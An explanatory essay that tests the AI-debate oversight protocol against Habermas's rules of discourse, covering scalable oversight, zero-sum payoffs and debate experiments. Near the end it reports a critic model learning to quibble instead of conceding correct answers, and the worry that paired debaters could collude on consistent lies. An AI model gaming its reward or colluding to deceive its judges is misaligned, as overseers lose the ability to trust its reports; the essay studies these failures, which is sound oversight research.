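# Habermas's Discourse Ethics and Adversarial AI Debate

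## Background: discourse, strategy and AI debate

Discourse ethics is a moral theory that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed from the early 1980s. It holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in an open discussion, free of coercion. AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, often a single human, decides which has won.

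Discourse ethics and AI debate both rely on argument to sort good claims from bad ones, but the arguers are in very different positions. In discourse ethics, they are like two flatmates who want a fair rule for sharing the cleaning. They need each other's consent, so each has to find reasons the other can accept, and either may change their mind along the way. In AI debate, they are like two advocates in front of a judge. They don't have to convince each other, and neither gains anything by being convinced, because only the judge's decision counts.

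Habermas built much of his philosophy on the difference between these two ways of talking. He died in March 2026 at 96 (Pensky, 2026, *Jürgen Habermas*).

### Communicative and strategic action

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), his main work, Habermas called what the flatmates do communicative action, in which people coordinate their behaviour by reaching an understanding that each of them accepts for reasons. Strategic action is the attempt to influence others in order to reach one's own goal. According to Bohman and Rehg's *Jürgen Habermas*, in the 2023 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person appeals to another's wishes or fears with a promise or a threat, and the other goes along because of what the bargain brings. A flatmate who threatens to tell the landlord about the cat may well get a clean bathroom, but the two still have no rule that both think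 fair.

Strategic action is not necessarily wrong. Habermas tended to describe strategic actors as egocentric, but the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists several critics who object that people can act strategically without being selfish, and can cooperate stably while they do it. A lawyer who fights for an innocent client is one example. Habermas also saw a place for strategic action. As Bohman and Rehg explain, he thought that complex societies need areas, above all markets, where everyone knows that everyone else is pursuing their own success and the law sets the limits. So knowing that AI debaters try to win does not settle whether AI debate is a good institution, but it does mean that their motives cannot supply what the flatmates' motives supply, and that the rules of the game have to make up for it.

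Habermas's theory of communicative action holds that a speaker implicitly vouches for three things: that the statement is true, that it is normatively right to make it in that situation, and that the speaker sincerely means it. He called these validity claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the sentence "the ice is thin" to show that the same words can be a statement and a warning at once. Suppose a walker calls it out to a skater at the edge of a lake. The skater can dispute its truth ("They drilled this morning, and it's thirty centimetres thick"), the walker's right to interfere ("You have no business telling me what to do"), or the walker's sincerity ("You just want the lake to yourself"). By speaking, the walker tacitly guarantees that good reasons are available if the skater asks for them, and the skater is free to accept or reject these claims.

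Habermas argues that there are exactly three validity claims, but the philosopher Andreas Dorschel pointed out that a listener might also reject a remark for its volume or style, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Habermas's argument begs the question. The list is still useful because each claim calls for a different kind of check. People can argue about truth and rightness, but as Bohman and Rehg explain, they assess sincerity by comparing a speaker's words with his conduct. If a son says he cares about his parents but never pays them any attention, he can't make the claim credible by arguing for it. This test is hard to apply to an AI model that defends an answer because somebody assigned it that answer.

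Habermas also believed that strategic uses of language depend on communicative ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, a lie works only because the listener first wrongly believes the speaker is telling the truth. Habermas wanted to conclude from such cases that communicative action is the basic form and that strategic action is parasitic on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most commentators think he failed to prove this. His observation about lying still holds, and it separates hidden strategy from open strategy. A liar exploits the listener's trust, but an advocate in court acts strategically in full view, as does an AI debater whose judge knows the rules, so the judge can discount what they say accordingly.

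### What Habermas means by discourse

Most conversation relies on agreement that nobody has to state. If a skater doubts a walker's warning about the ice, the walker can settle the matter by pointing to a crack. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes small repairs of this kind as part of everyday speech. When the disagreement persists, people may turn to discourse.

Habermas uses "discourse" to mean argument in which people give reasons in order to settle a disputed claim by agreement, not speech or conversation in general. The flatmates enter discourse when one proposes that whoever cooks should not have to clean, the other asks why, and they stop negotiating over tonight's dishes to discuss whether the rule is fair. The aim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to convince all the participants to accept the claim. The rules of discourse are roughly that anyone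 may join in, question and propose, and that nobody may use coercion to stop them.

Habermas's ideal leaves room for competition. He described the procedure of argument as a "ritualized competition for the better arguments", a phrase that Bohman and Rehg quote, and he thought that a conclusion deserves confidence only after severe criticism. An objection to AI debate that rested only on its being competitive would therefore fail. But in a discourse, the people who argue are also the people who have to be convinced. A flatmate whose proposal fails against a better argument loses nothing that matters, because both flatmates wanted a fair rule and now have one, whereas an advocate whose argument fails loses the case.

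### Why AI developers turn to debate

Developers commonly train AI models with human feedback, rewarding the outputs that people prefer. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) distinguished tasks by how much a human can do. Humans can demonstrate some tasks, such as classifying an image. They cannot perform others but can still judge the results, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In the hardest cases, a person cannot judge the result even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot without help.

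Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagined an AI system that works alone in a sealed data centre on research tasks worth 5 to 15 days of human labour, then sends back something like a research paper. Somebody has to decide whether to believe that paper. Programmers already face this problem. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described how OpenAI runs an AI reviewer over every code change its developers propose, so that people's ability to check code keeps pace with AI's ability to write it. Developers liked the reviewer, but one of the new risks is that they rely on it too much. They also can't simply replace the human checker with an automatic test. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that many tasks have subjective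 or fuzzy descriptions, so some human judgment has to remain even where the full output is too hard for an expert to check.

AI debate is one proposed answer. In the version proposed by Irving and colleagues, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning model. They hope that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone will recognise it once an opponent points it out. In their example, a person asks where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first model points out that the person's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only one small point at each step and need not know everything about travel. The method depends on the claim that lying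 is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

The game is zero-sum, which means that one player's gain equals the other's loss. If a statement raises one debater's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it lowers the opponent's from 50% to 40%. A debater that concedes a good point therefore hurts its own chance of winning. Irving and colleagues openly accept this consequence. They write that a model that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through should lose, even though sticking to the first answer would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn from each other. The flatmates' discussion is not zero-sum, because both can benefit when one of them suggests a better rule.

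Researchers usually test whether the opponent adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many of their mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Asking questions did not make up for the lack of an opponent that could locate that evidence.

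A newer experiment had a similar result. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one pair, the claims differed on whether American policy towards supersonic flight in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each with three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers asked human judges which claim they believed before and after reading. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

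The gain is real, but these judges were still wrong about two times in five, compared with half the time for random guessing. The result also does not hold for all judges. When weaker AI models served as judges, debate helped some and seemed to hurt others.

Carro and colleagues required each debater to stick to a line of reasoning that fitted its assigned side. They feared that without this instruction, models tuned to be truthful might drift towards a shared position and say the same thing in different words, which would have spoiled the debate. For Habermas, however, such convergence is the purpose of argument when it happens because both speakers care about the truth.

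### Questions of fact and questions of right

Carro and colleagues could report percentages because their questions have an answer key. For example, whether supersonic airliners carried passengers doesn't depend on what anyone concludes in a discussion. There is no answer key for whether the flatmate who cooks should be exempt from cleaning.

Habermas came to draw this line rather sharply. On one reading, his early work explained both truth and moral rightness by the agreement that people would reach in an ideal discussion. He later wrote, "I have given up an epistemic conception of truth" (quoted in *A Framework for Validating IS Research Based on a Pluralist Account*, 2017), meaning a conception that ties truth to what people would be justified in accepting. On his later view, a factual statement is true because of how the world is, and people could get it wrong even in an ideal discussion.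 Bohman and Rehg report that he continued to define moral rightness by ideal agreement.

An AI debate about a factual question succeeds if the judge picks the true answer, no matter who took part or was left out. On Habermas's theory, a verdict on whether a norm is right has nothing to match except the agreement of the people the norm affects, and one judge's decision, however careful, is not that agreement. Accuracy scores, which make up most of the evidence for AI debate, therefore cannot show that it also works for moral questions.

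Buhl and colleagues, who support AI debate, limit their proposal to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, excluding those that involve value judgements. Irving and colleagues aimed more broadly to teach AI systems complex human goals and preferences, and one of their sample questions is whether to interview a particular job applicant. That question is partly factual (what she has done before) and partly about fairness. Moral arguments often mix facts and values like this, since they depend on claims about what a rule would lead to. A debate might then settle a factual point that a discourse needs and leave the rest to the people concerned.

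The first question for the following sections is which of Habermas's conditions for discourse an AI debate meets and which it breaks. The second is whether a contest with one winner can serve an ideal of mutual understanding at all. Neither philosophers nor AI researchers seem to have checked the debate protocol against Habermas's rules one by one, so the comparison below is this report's own inference from two separate literatures, not a claim made in the works it cites.

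## Habermas's ideal speech situation and the consensus theory of moral validity

In his 1983 essay setting out discourse ethics, Habermas borrowed a sample of rules for discourse from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, but he never drew up a complete list of its conditions. He tried to show that people who argue already rely on these rules, and that a principle for testing moral norms follows from them. Hardly any commentator thinks he succeeded in deriving the principle, but the rules can still be useful without it.

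### The rules of discourse

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas identified rules at three levels. The first level is logic, where speakers must not contradict themselves and must apply their words consistently. A flatmate who calls it unfair that he cleans up after other people's parties must also call it unfair when they clean up after his. The second level covers sincerity and accountability. Each participant undertakes, at least implicitly, to assert only what she believes and, when asked, to justify it or explain why she won't. The third level protects the discussion from coercion, repression and inequality, so that people give way only to what Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument".

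The rules he took from Alexy belong to the third level:

1. Everyone who is able to speak and act may take part in a discourse.
2. (a) Everyone may question any assertion. (b) Everyone may introduce any assertion. (c) Everyone may express their attitudes, desires and needs.
3. No coercion, internal or external, may keep a speaker from using the rights in rules 1 and 2.

Coercion can be external, like a threat, or internal, which is harder to see. A flatmate may be free to say that the noise keeps her awake but never say it, because she has learned to think of her sleep as unimportant.

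Habermas thought that most arguments make their conclusions plausible without guaranteeing them, as Bohman and Rehg explain in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Unlike a deductive proof, such an argument is only as strong as the range of information and objections that people have considered. For example, a landlord who says that a flat needs no new boiler because the old one worked all winter has a decent argument until the tenant reports that her radiator has been cold since January. People can therefore trust such an argument only after severe criticism, and they can trust the criticism only if everyone with a relevant objection had the chance to raise it. On this account, leaving someone out is a moral wrong and also makes the conclusion less reliable.

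### Performative self-contradiction

To find out which rules people rely on when they argue, Habermas looked for performative self-contradictions. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* defines these as clashes between the content of a claim and a presupposition that the act of claiming needs in order to be valid, rather than between two contents. One example is G. E. Moore's sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it." Both halves can be true at once, so the contradiction arises only when someone asserts the sentence, because asserting that it is raining implies believing it. The example shows that speakers already rely on the rule of sincerity.

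The same test works for the right to ask questions. Suppose two flatmates announce, "We convinced Sam that the rota is fair by not letting him ask about it." They may have made Sam comply, and perhaps even worn him down until he stopped minding. But "convinced" means that he accepted their reasons, and they gave him no chance to test any.

In an essay collected in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy* (Benhabib and Dallmayr, 1990), Habermas's colleague Karl-Otto Apel argues that anyone who seriously enters an argument, even to attack the norms of argument, already relies on those norms. He called this an ultimate justification of ethics. Critics replied that people still have to decide whether to be reasonable at all. Apel answered that this decision determines whether people follow the norms, not whether the norms are valid.

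Habermas was more cautious, holding that the test identifies the rules of discourse without justifying them, and that no moral norm follows directly from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one scholar reports that he tried Apel's stronger argument in a draft and then dropped it. He instead argued, partly on empirical grounds, that people in modern societies have to coordinate their lives by talking and have no substitute for argument when talk breaks down, so they can't help relying on what argument presupposes. Better evidence about how people argue could prove him wrong about any particular rule.

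### Two principles for testing norms

The rules govern how people argue. Two principles, which Habermas called (D) and (U), connect discussion under these rules to the validity of a norm.

Under the 1983 version of (D), a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone taking part in a practical discourse (one about what people should do) approves of it or could approve of it. The 1983 version of (U) sets a more specific condition, that a norm is valid only if all those affected can accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance is likely to have for everyone's interests, and prefer these to the consequences of any known alternative.

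Suppose three flatmates consider the rule that whoever cooks need not clean. One of them works nights and never cooks at home, so if everyone follows the rule, she cleans the kitchen every day. The rule satisfies (D) only if all three can agree to it. (U) adds that before agreeing, they must consider what the rule would mean for each of them and compare it with a rota.

Habermas meant (U) to replace Kant's categorical imperative, the instruction to act only on principles one could will as universal laws. A person can carry out Kant's test alone, but Habermas wanted the flatmates to discuss the rule with each other, because each might misjudge how it looks from somebody else's position. The philosopher Christopher McMahon and others doubt that reasoning together differs so much from reasoning alone.

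In the 1990s Habermas changed both principles. Under the new (D), norms of action in general, legal as well as moral, are valid only if everyone they might affect could agree to them as participants in rational discourses. (U) became the specifically moral principle. Under its later form, a norm is valid if and only if all concerned could freely and jointly accept the foreseeable consequences and side effects of its general observance for each individual's interests and value-orientations.

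The words "if and only if" make (U) stronger because passing the test is now sufficient for a norm to be valid. In the 1983 version passing was only necessary, so a norm that passed might still have been invalid for some other reason. The mention of value-orientations widens what participants have to consider. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, says he included them so that discussion would not marginalise the worldviews of particular people or groups. He also expects participants to revise how they describe themselves and each other. For example, a flatmate who considers himself relaxed about housework may discover that the others see him as someone who leaves pans in the sink.

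In the same text, Habermas distinguishes agreement in his sense from a contract. If the night worker accepts the cooking rule because the others take £40 off her rent, each side has its own reason for accepting, and she might have refused at £30. In a discourse, participants must accept the norm for reasons that hold from everyone's position. A procedure that leads to a settlement both sides accept may be useful without producing this kind of agreement.

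(U) also does not apply to every question about how to live. From the early 1990s Habermas separated moral questions, about what is equally good for everyone, from ethical ones, about what a good life is for a particular person or group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Tom, who is thinking of becoming a doctor. Whether medicine suits him depends on his background, talents and desires, and nobody needs to show that everyone should study it. The moral question is only whether anyone in his circumstances may do so. It is reasonable to expect universal agreement on the moral question but not on the ethical one.

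Critics including Hilary Putnam and Seyla Benhabib argue that Habermas can't keep the two kinds of question apart, because people's ideas of a good life influence which consequences of a norm they find acceptable. Habermas himself wrote of a "remnant of the good at the core of the right". So when people fail to agree on a norm, it may be unclear whether they argued badly or the question was never one on which everyone could agree.

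### The attempted derivation of (U)

Habermas wanted (U) to be more than his own moral conviction. In 1983 he proposed to derive it from two premises: the rules of discourse, and a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm. Habermas later sketched how the argument would run, with (D) supplying the idea of justification:

1. People argue in order to convince one another. They therefore have to presuppose that everyone with a relevant contribution can take part, that all have an equal opportunity to contribute, that they mean what they say, and that only the better reasons move them to say yes or no.
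2. If everyone concerned takes part with equal rights, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests can influence the outcome.
3. If nobody deceives or coerces anyone else, nothing except reasons can tip the balance.
4. If all of them are trying to reach agreement, they can accept a norm only jointly.
5. So a norm that they justify in this way is one whose consequences for each person they can all accept together, which is what (U) requires.

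The second step looks the weakest. Equal rights to speak don't by themselves give everyone's interests equal weight. A lodger in a family's house might hear every argument about the use of the bathroom, ask whatever she likes and object freely. The family could still reply that her convenience counts for less because it isn't her house. Nobody would have silenced or deceived her. To show that the family's reason is bad, she would need the premise that everyone's interests matter equally, which is very close to the conclusion Habermas wanted to reach.

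Critics often objected that his argument is circular. Habermas answered that the presuppositions of argument have no moral content. Inclusion means only that access to the discussion is open, and truthfulness is a duty people have as arguers. This answer avoids the circle, but it makes the second step harder to defend. If the rules govern only conduct during an argument, it is unclear how they can determine what people owe one another afterward.

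According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither Habermas's critics nor his followers believe that the derivation works, with the possible exception of William Rehg. In the encyclopedia's older entry, Bohman and Rehg write that a successful version would probably need the presuppositions of argument, an account of what an unconditional obligation is, and (D). That argument is more plausible, but it starts from (D), and anyone who doubts that valid norms need everyone's agreement will not grant it.

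Habermas gradually gave up the claim that (U) could be logically derived and presented it as the result of abduction, or inference to the best explanation. He started from people in modern societies, who no longer share a religion or a picture of the good life that could settle their moral disputes, but go on arguing as if reasons could settle them. (U) would explain what they are doing. Habermas thought they could adopt it as a working rule, provided it proved useful and led to no counterintuitive results. It should, for example, select norms that express human rights.

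An explanation that fits modern Western societies may only describe their habits. Habermas saw this problem and hoped to answer it by connecting (U) with argument itself, which he assumed exists in all cultures. He also admitted that the connection needed support from a theory of modernisation. The philosopher Amy Allen sees this support as part of the problem, because the theory treats European modernity as the outcome of a learning process that other societies have yet to complete.

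Benhabib argued instead that (U) is redundant, and that (D) should rest openly on two moral premises, which she called universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. The first is that everyone who can speak deserves respect as a partner in the discussion, and the second is that everyone has the same rights in it. This gives up Habermas's hope of refuting a sceptic who rejects both premises. Still, her position seems more candid than his, since he kept adding stronger premises to make his argument work.

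If Benhabib is right, saying that a procedure breaks the rules of discourse is a moral criticism. Its designers may be treating some people as less than equal partners, but they are not contradicting themselves. The criticism is still serious for anyone who accepts the two premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many commentators who are unconvinced by discourse ethics as a complete moral theory still find it plausible as a model for evaluating formal dialogues, such as the deliberations of a medical ethics committee. AI debate can be evaluated in the same way, whether or not (U) can be derived.

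### An ideal that no real discussion meets

No discussion has ever included everyone a general moral norm affects, because some of those people are children, some live far away, and some are not yet born. Even in a small group, nobody can be certain that all the others spoke freely and meant what they said.

In the early 1970s Habermas used the term "ideal speech situation" for the conditions under which only the better argument would decide: open participation, equal rights to speak and question, and no coercion. He later became unhappy with the term because it suggested a state of affairs that real discussions should measure up to. As Bohman and Rehg explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to describe the conditions as presuppositions that participants have to make even though they are rarely true and nobody can verify them. A flatmate who says, "We settled this fairly,"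 presupposes that nobody was too frightened to object. She can't prove this, but it still guides what she does. If she learns the next day that Sam kept quiet for fear of losing his room, she has a reason to take the statement back.

Apel's essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's volume addresses the charge that discourse ethics is utopian. The critics he has in mind think that utopians underestimate how complicated life is, and that people who try to build a perfect society end up planning everyone else's life. Apel replies that discourse ethics supplies a regulative idea in Kant's sense, a standard people can use to guide improvement without expecting to meet it fully, and not a description of a future society.

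Apel also points to institutions that people have already improved in this way. A parliament that decides by majority is not an ideal discourse, but unlike a dictatorship it has at least some procedure for bringing out the interests of those concerned. A constitutional court can then call on the parliament to justify its laws. Apel accepts that such institutions need power, since a state without it could not protect free discussion from strong interest groups. He also warns that a limited group can easily reach a real agreement that harms a third party, so the interest in everyone's possible agreement has to remain as a check.

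This is a good answer to the charge that an unreachable ideal is useless, but it doesn't help much with the more modest complaint that the ideal doesn't rank imperfect discussions. Suppose a town can either bring 12 residents together for a weekend to question each other closely, or collect one written comment from each of 10,000 residents. Rules 1 to 3 don't determine how much opportunity for questioning is worth giving up so that more people have a say.

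The rules are more useful for finding faults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas later held that people may regard an outcome as reasonable only as long as they find no obvious exclusion, suppressed argument, manipulation or self-deception in how they reached it. Bohman and Rehg conclude that the best available result for most moral rules is a partial justification, in which the arguments for a rule have not convinced everyone but nobody reasonable has conclusively defeated them.

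An outside observer can see only some of these faults. Bohman and Rehg point out that a neutral observer can check whether speakers followed the official rules of a debate, but only the participants can judge whether they tested each other's arguments severely. For example, a chairman may give every speaker five minutes, yet nobody may raise the most important objection.

### Truth, rightness and the missing answer key

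For a time Habermas explained truth in much the same way as moral rightness. In 1971 he wrote that the "truth condition of propositions is the potential assent of all others" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He developed the idea in his 1973 essay "Wahrheitstheorien" ("Theories of Truth"). On this theory, a statement is true if people could defend it with reasons that everyone would accept in an ideal discussion. The assent has to be potential because a whole group can agree on something false, so its actual agreement proves little.

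The theory was attractive because people can't set their beliefs aside and compare them with the world. When somebody doubts a statement, they can only offer further reasons and evidence. Létourneau (2006), in *A Discussion Of Habermas’ Reading And Use Of Toulmin’s Model Of Argumentation*, writes that Habermas drew on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and wanted to return the question of truth to the scientists who argue over statements. But the theory also faced a charge of circularity, since people would seem to need a second consensus to decide whether the first was a good one. Habermas answered that the formal properties of the discussion, such as the rules above, decide this.

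Habermas described arguments using a model by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which a speaker supports a claim with data and a general principle that links the data to the claim. Toulmin also allowed exceptions and qualifiers such as "almost certainly". Létourneau objects that Habermas dropped both because he wanted claims that a discussion can settle with a clear yes or no. The omission matters for (U), which refers to foreseeable consequences, because most forecasts of a rule's effects are uncertain. Two people may both accept a rule at a 5% risk of harm but disagree about it at 20%.

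The main problem for the consensus theory of truth is that even an excellent justification can support a false statement. Habermas makes this point in *Communicative Ethics*, which first appeared in German in 1996. There he still defends an "epistemic concept of truth" and tries to solve the problem by extending the discussion indefinitely. On this view, anyone who calls a statement true commits to defending it against all future objections.

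By the time of *Truth and Justification*, published in German in 1999, Habermas had changed his mind. The book answers what he called a "contextualist challenge to the realist intuition". Rorty (2003) quotes the phrase in his review of the book. The challenge is that if people can only justify statements to each other, it is doubtful whether anything is valid beyond their own circle. Habermas replied with the view described earlier, that a statement is true because of how the world is. In his view, people still talk about the world in their own language and still argue when a belief runs into trouble, but in everyday life they show what they take to be true by acting on it, as a skater does by stepping onto a frozen lake.

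Commentators disagree about this change. Létourneau says that Habermas still held his consensus theory in *Truth and Justification*. Bohman and Rehg say in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that he replaced it with a form of realism, and they have the better evidence, including Habermas's own statement that he had given up an epistemic conception of truth. Létourneau may have meant that Habermas still believed people test disputed truth claims by arguing about them. Habermas continued to treat agreement after a good argument as a sign of truth, but he no longer defined truth by it.

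Habermas did not make the same change for moral rightness. A lake freezes whether or not anyone agrees that it has, but the social world consists of relationships that people regard as legitimate, and it does not exist apart from what they think and do. Habermas therefore held that agreement on a fact merely indicates that the statement is true, while agreement on a norm helps to make the norm valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rightness in this sense as "ideal warranted assertibility", or what people would be justified in asserting under ideal conditions.

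Under this theory, a group can still agree on something that is wrong. The three flatmates may all accept a cleaning rule because one of them has hidden that he is moving out next month. They would not all have accepted it after an honest discussion. The theory also has a gap, because Habermas calls rightness analogous to truth but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, never explains which features of the two correspond.

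On Habermas's theory, then, moral questions have no answer key like the one factual questions have. Researchers could try to make one by asking 500 people or a panel of ethicists for their verdicts. A high score against that key would show that the procedure matches the respondents' opinions, and researchers would still have to ask how freely the respondents formed those opinions and how well informed they were.

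Other moral theories allow for an answer key. A utilitarian, who thinks the right rule is the one that produces the most happiness, could in principle check an answer by adding up the happiness each rule produces. Under Habermas's theory, researchers can still score forecasts of the consequences that (U) refers to, such as whether excusing the cook leads to a dirtier kitchen, but they can't score whether each person can accept those consequences.

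Habermas concludes that the features of the process of argumentation must explain why anyone should presume its results valid. Evaluating a procedure for moral questions therefore requires examining how people conduct it.

### Six conditions to check

The table below lists six conditions for this purpose, though Habermas did not set them out in this form. The first five combine the rules of discourse with his requirement of sincerity, and the sixth comes from his definition of discourse as argument aimed at agreement.

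The aim of agreement is the most disputed of the six. Jezierska argues in *With Habermas against Habermas* that deliberation should aim at understanding, with consensus and disagreement as equal possible outcomes. Habermas was less rigid than this criticism suggests, since he also allowed that a discussion can reasonably end without consensus. A discussion that ends in disagreement can therefore still pass if the participants try to convince one another.

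| Condition | Basis in Habermas | Question to ask about a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Rule 1 and (D) | Can everyone whom the decision affects take part? |
| Equal rights to speak and question | Rules 2a and 2b | Can each participant challenge any claim and introduce new ones? |
| Expression of needs | Rule 2c and (U) | Can people say for themselves what they want and how a norm would affect them? |
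| Sincerity | Second level of rules | Do speakers believe what they assert, and does their conduct fit their words? |
| Freedom from coercion | Rule 3 | Does anything other than reasons, such as a threat or a deception, lead people to say yes? |
| Aim of agreement | Definition of discourse | Do the speakers try to convince each other, and would they change their minds for a better argument? |

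## The 2018 AI debate protocol tested against the rules of discourse

Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two equally ill patients, one aged 30 and the other 70. In Habermas's theory, whether the younger patient should get the bed depends on which rule everyone affected could accept after an open discussion. In AI debate, two models would argue about it and a judge would pick a winner. How far this meets the conditions for discourse depends on the debate's exact rules, which researchers have changed several times since 2018.

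### The game and the training

In the version by Irving and colleagues, debater A might answer that the younger patient should get the bed, and debater B might disagree or give the same answer. They then argue in short turns, up to a fixed limit. The judge's instructions might be to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.

A and B can be two copies of one model. The model debates against itself many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kind of play that wins. Irving and colleagues took this method, called self-play, from programs that had used it to learn the board game Go. People can't judge that many debates, so another model learns to predict their verdicts and judges most of the debates.

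The protocol requires a debate only during training. Afterwards, the developers can stop the game once a model has stated its answer, so a doctor who asks about the bed gets only that answer. The doctor may never hear any reasons for it, whereas people in a discourse accept a result because of the reasons they have heard.

The debaters also don't list every consideration. If A says the younger patient has more years to gain, B attacks the part of that claim that looks weakest, and the rest of the debate follows that one point. Irving and colleagues compare all the possible arguments to a tree and a debate to a single path through it. They think a path chosen by two strong opponents is good evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can guess which of two professional Go players is better by watching one game. But in a moral debate, a consideration may matter a great deal to somebody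 and still lie on a path that neither debater takes.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an argument from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much work they take to solve. In it, they replace the judge with a computer program that can do only a modest amount of work. Alone, the program can solve only easy problems. If a model gives it a proposed solution, it can also judge problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. Each further round, in which one model answers the other, widens the range of problems it can judge. If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the program can judge any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

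"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose A says that there are 80,000 primes below one million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge has no time to count them. A has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and B points to it. A then splits that half, and after about 20 splits they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

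The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no errors, so Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) warns against concluding from the proof that people could supervise models on all these problems, and argues that oversight research should focus on how models learn to solve them.

With real models and human judges, lying may still be harder than refuting a lie, because a lie has to fit the surrounding facts. Irving and colleagues played an informal game in which two debaters, but not the judge, could see a photo of a cat or a dog, and found it extremely difficult to lie. For example, a liar who claims that a cat's green eye is a blade of grass has to explain why there is no green just above or below it.

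"AI Safety via Debate" also describes a small experiment in which two programs argued over which digit a handwritten image showed, while a judge program saw only six of the image's pixels. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games if the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and 74.4% if it did not.

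This reasoning covers only part of the question about the bed. If A claims that 30-year-olds survive intensive care more often than equally ill 70-year-olds, B can ask for the hospital's figures, and the judge can read them. But B can't use figures to refute the claim that a person with more years ahead has a stronger right to treatment. The debaters can split that claim into smaller ones, but in the end the judge has to consult her own moral convictions.

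Irving and colleagues saw this difficulty. They write that a reader could believe in debate about cats and dogs but still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, and they ask whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. They propose choosing a subject on which people tend to be biased and measuring how the bias changes when the debate has two or three steps instead of one. It would be useful to measure this in a judge who favours patients of her own age. But the researchers would need an answer key to call her first view wrong, and on Habermas's theory moral questions don't have one.

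### No outcome is better for both

The payoffs give the debaters no reason to look for a rule that everyone affected could accept. If the judge reports a probability p that A is right, A earns 2p − 1 and B earns 1 − 2p, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. At p = 0.8, A earns 0.6 and B earns −0.6, and at p = 0.5 both earn nothing. The same formulas give the average payoffs if the judge names a winner instead, because when a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1 and A wins with probability p, A earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average.

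The two payoffs always sum to zero. If a statement moves the judge from p to another probability q, A's payoff changes by 2(q − p) and B's by −2(q − p), so no outcome is better than another for both debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses the payoffs p and 1 − p, which sum to one, but this only rescales the numbers.

Now suppose B proposes that the hospital draw lots. Both patients might accept a lottery, because it gives them the same chance. If the judge likes the idea, p might fall from 0.6 to 0.4, in which case B gains 0.4 and A loses 0.4. A therefore has a reason to attack the lottery however fair it is. Even if both debaters had answered "draw lots" from the start, their payoffs would still add up to zero, so they would have to compete over who defended the idea better. B can gain by using the lottery as an argument against A, but the protocol doesn't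 reward either debater for finding a rule that both sides could accept.

The patients have a conflict too, since only one of them can have the bed. But a discourse would be about the rule for deciding who gets it, and anyone who lives long enough will be the younger patient at one time and the older one at another. They can therefore look for a rule acceptable from both positions.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes how a model changed under payoffs of this kind. One copy of a model solved maths problems, and another copy criticised the solutions in front of a weaker AI judge. The solver's reward was its share of the judge's votes, and the critic's reward was the rest. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. Early in training it often conceded, but later it rarely did and had started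 to quibble, for instance about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Another critic, told to make the strongest possible case against the solution, ended up behaving the same way. The instruction to be fair had no lasting effect because the reward penalised fairness.

Irving and colleagues rejected the obvious remedy of rewarding both debaters when both are honest. Developers have no independent way of recognising honesty, so the two models could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward. Apel similarly warned that a small group can easily reach an agreement at somebody else's expense. Kenton and colleagues tried debates that could end in a draw, but in preliminary tests these did no better than training without a critic.

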